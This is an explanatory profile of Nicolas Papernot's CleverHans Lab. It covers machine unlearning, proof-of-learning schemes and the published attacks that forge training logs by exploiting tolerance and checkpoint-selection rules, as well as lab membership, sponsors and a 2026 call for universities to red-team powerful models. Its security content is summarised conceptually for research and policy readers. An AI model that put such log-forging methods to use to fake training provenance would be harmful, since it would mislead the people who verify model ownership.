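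Blocking an output does not remove the data either. To block pictures of Spiderman, a filter has to recognise him, so the system as a whole still contains information about him. Users can also supply missing facts. If a developer removes someone's records but the model has learned about similar people, a user who enters that person's address and age may still get a correct guess about their health.

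The paper also notes that developers have to plan for methods like SISA before training starts, so these methods cannot help with an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. They are also very expensive at that scale. The group doubts that unlearning will ever ensure full legal compliance, and advises policymakers to treat it as a best effort with imperfect results. Papernot co-authored the paper, and its conclusions are considerably less optimistic than the hopes for unlearning in 2019.

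He has nevertheless continued to work on methods for language models. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024), which appeared at a 2025 conference, is about examples that a developer puts in a model's prompt instead of using for training. Such examples never change the model's parameters, so deleting one does not require retraining. Papernot's homepage also lists *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) and a 2025 paper on poor evaluations of inexact unlearning, which according to its title create "a false sense of privacy".

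Researchers in the wider field have not agreed on what "unlearning" means. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the research as still at an early stage, with basic problems in defining and evaluating unlearning. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term for language models, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes splitting it in two.

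### Proof-of-learning

The lab's other main line of work began with the problem of stolen models. If someone steals a model, the thief and the owner have the same parameters, and each can claim to have trained them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trainers keep a record that would be very hard to produce without doing the training. A company could also use this kind of record to check that outside computers it hired had done their share of a training run correctly.

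The trainer logs checkpoints of the model's parameters at regular intervals, along with the examples used at each step, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the step size. The trainer then encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief therefore cannot copy the log and claim to have published it first.

The verifier starts with the first checkpoint. A new network's parameters are drawn at random from a known distribution, so a statistical test can check whether the checkpoint's parameters fit it. Without this test, a thief could claim that the stolen model's parameters were the random starting values and log a few more steps of training. In the team's experiments, the test detected training after seven steps on average for one network and after a single step for another. A trainer who starts from an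 existing model has to supply a proof for that model too.

Next, the verifier repeats some of the training. In each pass through the data, the verifier picks out the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint W(t), runs the next k steps with the logged data and settings, and compares the result W′(t+k) with the logged checkpoint W(t+k). The log passes if

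d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) ≤ δ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of parameters and δ is the tolerance. The largest changes get the attention because honest training usually moves in small steps, whereas a false log is likely to contain a jump somewhere. In the team's experiments a pass took 390 steps. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, a verifier who checked the five largest changes would repeat 50 steps, or about 13% of the pass.

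The tolerance is necessary because computers do not reproduce a training run exactly. Small differences in hardware and software alter the results slightly, and these errors build up. The team measured the errors as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was about 0.1% for a single step but 95.5% over a full run of 78,000 steps, even with the same starting parameters, data order and settings. The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough to keep the error well below that of a full rerun, and many trainers already save that often.

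Jia and colleagues argued that a thief would gain nothing by working backwards from the final parameters, because each backward step takes at least as much computation as a training step. For other ways of faking a log, they relied mainly on experiments and had no general proof of security.

### The attacks and what survived them

The first attack on Papernot's new scheme came five months later, from Zhejiang University in China. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) drew on adversarial examples, Papernot's earlier subject. They altered training examples much as an attacker alters a model's inputs, so that training on them appeared to lead to the checkpoints they wanted. They reported that this took significantly less work than honest training.

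The seven researchers who wrote the original paper then re-examined the scheme with a new colleague in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They could not get one of the Zhejiang attacks to work, and another worked only if the attacker could choose how often to save checkpoints, which is the verifier's choice. But they agreed that the scheme was not secure, and presented their own attacks, which needed less computation and worked under a wider range of settings. One exploits the fixed tolerance, and another the rule of checking only the largest changes.

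Both attacks produce logs with steps that honest training could not have produced, but that the verifier misses. Checking every step would stop the second attack, but would mean repeating the whole training run. The first is harder to fix, because a lower tolerance may also reject honest trainers. Setting the tolerance well would require a better understanding of the errors that hardware introduces.

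One part of the original claim held up. Fang and colleagues found no efficient way to produce a fully valid log, in which every step is real and the last step ends at the stolen parameters. They tried reordering the training data, but no single example moved the forger's model closer to the stolen one. They also tried making artificial data, but steps towards the stolen model tended to undo the ordinary training. A thief is unlikely to succeed by luck, because two runs that differed only in their random choices ended about 71 units apart, although the parameter vectors were only about 55 units long.

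None of this rules out a method that needs little computation, and Fang and colleagues left the question open. They kept the timestamps and data signatures but dropped the earlier advice to publish the training data, since a trainer can commit to the data cryptographically and show it to the verifier in private. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with the first formal account of proof-of-learning and lists a version that withstands attack as an unsolved problem.

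The original scheme did not use heavier cryptography because it was too slow for training large networks. Fang and colleagues suggested bringing some of it back. Work on unlearning supported a similar conclusion. In a talk abstract published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Papernot discusses unlearning and then argues more generally that learning algorithms and cryptographic protocols need to be designed together. He took this approach in his later papers. The bibliography dblp lists work on confidential proofs of fair training for decision trees (2023) and of differentially private training (2024), and a December 2025 paper with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser on letting the public verify private training.

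### Other work on training data

Several of the lab's other projects concern who has a claim to training data and how that data affects a model. Dataset inference, from 2021, tests whether a model was trained on a particular owner's data, and Jia and colleagues describe it as a way to identify a stolen model that carries no watermark. Papernot and others extended the idea to language models in 2024. Confidential and Private Collaborative Learning (CaPC), also from 2021, is for organisations that want to learn from one another's data without handing it over. The best-known of these papers appeared in *Nature* in July 2024, with Ilia Shumailov, a former postdoctoral researcher in the group, as first author. The paper reports that models degrade when each generation trains on material that earlier models produced, an effect known as model collapse. This effect gives developers a practical reason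 to know where their training data came from, apart from privacy law or ownership disputes.

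## Growth in people, funding and public AI safety work

Students led most of the lab's work on unlearning and proof-of-learning. Anvith Thudi was an undergraduate when he became first author of the 2021 paper on forging training logs, and Hengrui Jia was in the first year of his doctorate when he and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. The lab grew quickly in its first three years and has had about 20 members at a time since then.

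### Who joined, and when

According to Papernot's homepage, seven people joined in fall 2019: a doctoral student, a visiting doctoral student, three master's students and two undergraduates. The visitor, Varun Chandrasekaran, came from the University of Wisconsin, where Papernot's earlier co-author Somesh Jha worked. David Lie co-supervised the doctoral student, Adelin Travers, and Marzyeh Ghassemi co-supervised one of the master's students. Papernot had mentioned both professors when he explained his move to Toronto.

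The fall 2020 intake was larger, with 11 people, including the first postdoctoral fellow, Adam Dziedzic, and four doctoral students: Jia, Jonas Guan, Stephan Rabanser and Mohammad Yaghini. Jia had co-written the first unlearning paper in 2019, before he began his doctorate.

The table below compares the first intake with the lab's membership at two later dates. The middle column comes from an undated roster on the lab's website. The roster is probably from about 2022, since it lists Thudi as an undergraduate and he started his doctorate that fall. The other two columns come from Papernot's homepage as of April 2026.

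| | Fall 2019 | About 2022 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellows | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Doctoral students, including visitors | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Master's students | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Undergraduates | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Research interns | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 20 | 18 |

The lab's total membership has hardly changed since about 2022, but it now has nearly twice as many doctoral students and no undergraduates. Doctoral students can stay with a problem for longer; Rabanser, for instance, spent five years in the group. Half of the 18 current members have a second adviser, so Papernot shares their supervision, and perhaps their cost, with other professors.

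Undergraduates did a good deal of the early research. Christopher Choquette-Choo spent one academic year in the group as an engineering student, and the lab's page on him lists four papers he co-wrote, including those on unlearning and proof-of-learning. Some undergraduates, such as Thudi and Sierra Wyllie, later became graduate students in the lab. Wyllie's website describes her as a member in the third year of her undergraduate degree, and she began a master's in 2025.

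In its advice to applicants, the CleverHans Lab asks undergraduates who take on a project during term to work at least ten hours a week from September to April. Postdoctoral applicants must already have published at a leading security or machine learning conference. Papernot meets each student for half an hour a week, and the whole group meets weekly to discuss new ideas and current projects. He helps students frame problems, interpret results and draft papers, but the lab tells them not to expect him to write their code.

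Papernot's homepage lists 54 former members, many of them interns or visitors who stayed for a few months. Dziedzic, Franziska Boenisch and Thorsten Eisenhofer are now assistant professors at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Chandrasekaran is an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Choquette-Choo is a research scientist at OpenAI. Rabanser went to Princeton as a postdoctoral fellow. These posts come from Papernot's list, and some of its entries are out of date. Two former interns still appear under Google Brain, which Google merged into Google DeepMind in 2023.

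### How the group took the CleverHans name

The lab's website gives no founding date, and Papernot's group may have called itself CleverHans informally before putting the name in writing. The earliest dated trace of the lab is from July 2020, less than a year after he arrived in Toronto. On 17 July, Bourtoule and colleagues posted a new version of their unlearning paper with a link to code in a GitHub account called "cleverhans-lab". Three days later, Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot explained the paper in a post on cleverhans.io, the blog Papernot had started with Ian Goodfellow. In January 2022, *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* thanked "members of CleverHans Lab" for their feedback.

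The blog's authorship changed gradually. In the CleverHans Lab's list of posts, Goodfellow's name last appears on the April 2018 post about privacy. Papernot then wrote one post alone and several with other researchers, such as Nicholas Frosst and Matthew Jagielski, before the post on unlearning. Members of the lab wrote most of the later ones. The site now also lists the lab's members and papers and gives advice to applicants.

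The lab took over the library as well, with Guan as the point of contact. The library is still much better known among programmers than any code the group has written since. About 6,300 people have bookmarked it on GitHub, compared with 180 for the unlearning code, the next most popular of the 31 projects on the lab's account. The name linked the new group to software that many researchers already knew, though Papernot has not publicly explained why he chose the name.

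### The mission and who pays for it

On its front page, the CleverHans Lab says it works to advance security and privacy because a model's predictions are often fragile, don't show the reasoning behind them, and may be dangerously wrong. It concludes that society must be able to trust machine learning and "hold to account" the systems that use it. The lab tries to help developers build secure systems.

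The same page names 19 current and past sponsors:

- **Companies:** Amazon, Apple, Ericsson, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
- **Public research funders:** CIFAR, the Canada Foundation for Innovation, the New Frontiers in Research Fund, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada (NSERC) and the Ontario Research Fund.
- **Defence and intelligence bodies:** the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which is Canada's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency; Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC); and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA).
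- **Philanthropic funders:** Schmidt Sciences and the Sloan Foundation.
- **Host institutions:** the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute.

An older version of the CleverHans Lab's front page listed 11 sponsors. It must date from after October 2021, because it includes Meta, which was called Facebook until then. The page later added eight more sponsors, which are Amazon, Apple, Ericsson, ServiceNow, CSE, DRDC, Schmidt Sciences and the Sloan Foundation. So the lab gained sponsors of several kinds after its membership had levelled off.

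Acknowledgements in the lab's papers show when some of this support arrived. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (January 2022) lists Microsoft, Intel, DARPA and Canadian research funders as sponsors. DARPA's support came through GARD, a programme on defending models against adversarial examples and other kinds of deception, so Papernot's first research subject was still attracting funding. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) also lists Amazon, Apple, Meta and the Sloan Foundation. *Confidential Guardian* (May 2025) does not list DARPA or Intel, but adds DRDC, which provided support through a joint grant with NSERC and the software company ServiceNow.

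All three papers acknowledge Papernot's chair and some form of NSERC grant, and credit Ontario, the federal government and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors with providing resources for the research. Some of the newer support followed from Papernot's own awards. He won a Sloan fellowship in 2022 and an AI2050 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences in 2024, and both funders then appeared among the lab's sponsors.

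The front page and the acknowledgements do not list amounts, and some sponsors contributed equipment or services instead of money, so they do not show how much of the lab's budget comes from companies or from defence. CSE does not appear in any of the three acknowledgements, and the front page does not specify what the agency supported.

The lab has close connections with Google, although Google is not on its sponsor list. Papernot says on his homepage that he still spends time at Google DeepMind, and he lists two of his current master's students as "DeepMind Scholars". He has also supervised interns at Google. In 2020 he co-hosted one with Nicholas Carlini, who had broken Papernot's distillation defence four years earlier. The homepage lists Google as the affiliation of five former members or interns, including Ilia Shumailov, who was first author on the model collapse paper.

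### The renewed chair

CIFAR announced on 3 July 2025 that it had renewed the chairs of Papernot and three other professors through the Vector Institute. When Brooks asked what the funding had done for his research, Papernot said that in his first term the group had discovered new security threats to machine learning and had "pioneered the field of machine unlearning for deep neural networks".

Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that earlier researchers could already remove data from models trained with simpler algorithms. Those methods did not work well for neural networks, and the lab contributed a practical method that did.

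Papernot also said that sharing desks with other researchers in Vector's office made it easier to work with professors from other departments and universities. His publications offer some evidence of this. Sheila McIlraith, whose chair CIFAR renewed at the same time as his, co-authored his 2026 paper on unlearning in language models. Yaoliang Yu, another of the four, called the money essential for attracting and keeping the best students.

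Papernot said that CIFAR had played "an essential role" in creating the right environment for his group to grow. The lab grew during his first term as a CIFAR chair and acknowledged the chair throughout. But Papernot benefits from the programme, and the lab had many other sponsors by 2025, so it is unclear from his statement how much the chair contributed to that growth.

### Conferences and research funding

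As the group grew, Papernot took on more work for the wider field. He co-founded the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) and co-chaired its programme in its first two years, 2023 and 2024, overseeing the review and selection of papers.

Research like the lab's had previously been split between the security and machine learning communities. The unlearning and proof-of-learning papers, for example, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security, while the papers on dataset inference and collaborative learning went to ICLR, a machine learning conference. SaTML gave this research a conference of its own. Papernot's homepage lists three of his papers at SaTML in 2025 and one in 2026. He is also a programme co-chair of the Symposium on Security and Privacy for 2026 and 2027.

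Papernot also has a public role in research funding, as a co-director of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) Research Program at CIFAR, according to the CleverHans Lab's *Prof. Nicolas Papernot* page. The Canadian government launched CAISI in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced AI. CIFAR runs the institute's research that independent researchers propose and lead, while the National Research Council of Canada runs its government-directed projects. The CIFAR programme therefore funds AI safety research at universities and similar institutions, including work outside Papernot's own specialty.

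CIFAR now pays for Papernot's chair and relies on him to help lead a funding programme. Such overlap is common in a small research community, where the people best able to judge proposals often hold grants themselves. It also gives him more say in Canadian AI safety research than the size of his lab would suggest.

### The call for independent testing

In June 2026 the University of Toronto announced that the lab had built and tested an AI-driven computer worm in an isolated network, to warn defenders about the threat. That September, Papernot argued in an interview with the university's news service that researchers outside the AI companies should test powerful models before release (Bresge, 2026, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*).

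Papernot argues that many systems have just enough protection to make attacking them not worth the effort. AI greatly reduces the cost of an attack, so protection that used to be adequate may no longer deter anyone. He would first invest in familiar measures, such as stronger authentication and better protection for critical systems, and does not see a highly sophisticated AI defence as the answer.

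But defenders also need to know what new models can do, and Papernot said outsiders cannot easily judge whether a model is safe if only its developer can examine it. Ideally, companies would provide evidence about how their systems work and what data they use. The lab's work on confidential proofs of training is based on the idea that cryptography could let them do this without revealing trade secrets. Papernot said these methods were still too expensive to use at scale, so for now the public has to trust the companies. He sees independent evaluation, clearer testing methods and more openness as ways to reduce the need for that trust.

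Papernot proposed universities as a "transparency bridge" between companies, governments and the public. Universities already follow strict ethical and security rules, and they normally publish their research for others to examine. He wants them to test powerful models in contained environments, try to break the safeguards, and report what they find. Companies would gain credibility they cannot easily establish alone, and governments could use the results without seeming to interfere.

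Some companies were already moving in this direction. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) described a Google DeepMind trial of model testing in cryptographically secure environments. The trial suggests that such methods are becoming usable, but a pilot does not contradict Papernot's point about cost at scale. By that autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI were also expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. Huo found doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

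Universities could have the second problem too. Papernot was speaking to his own university's news service about a role that universities would gain. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, have sponsored his lab, and he still spends time at Google DeepMind. Through these ties he learns how companies build and test models, which is useful. But a university evaluator with similar ties would need to disclose them, and perhaps stay out of tests of a sponsor's models.
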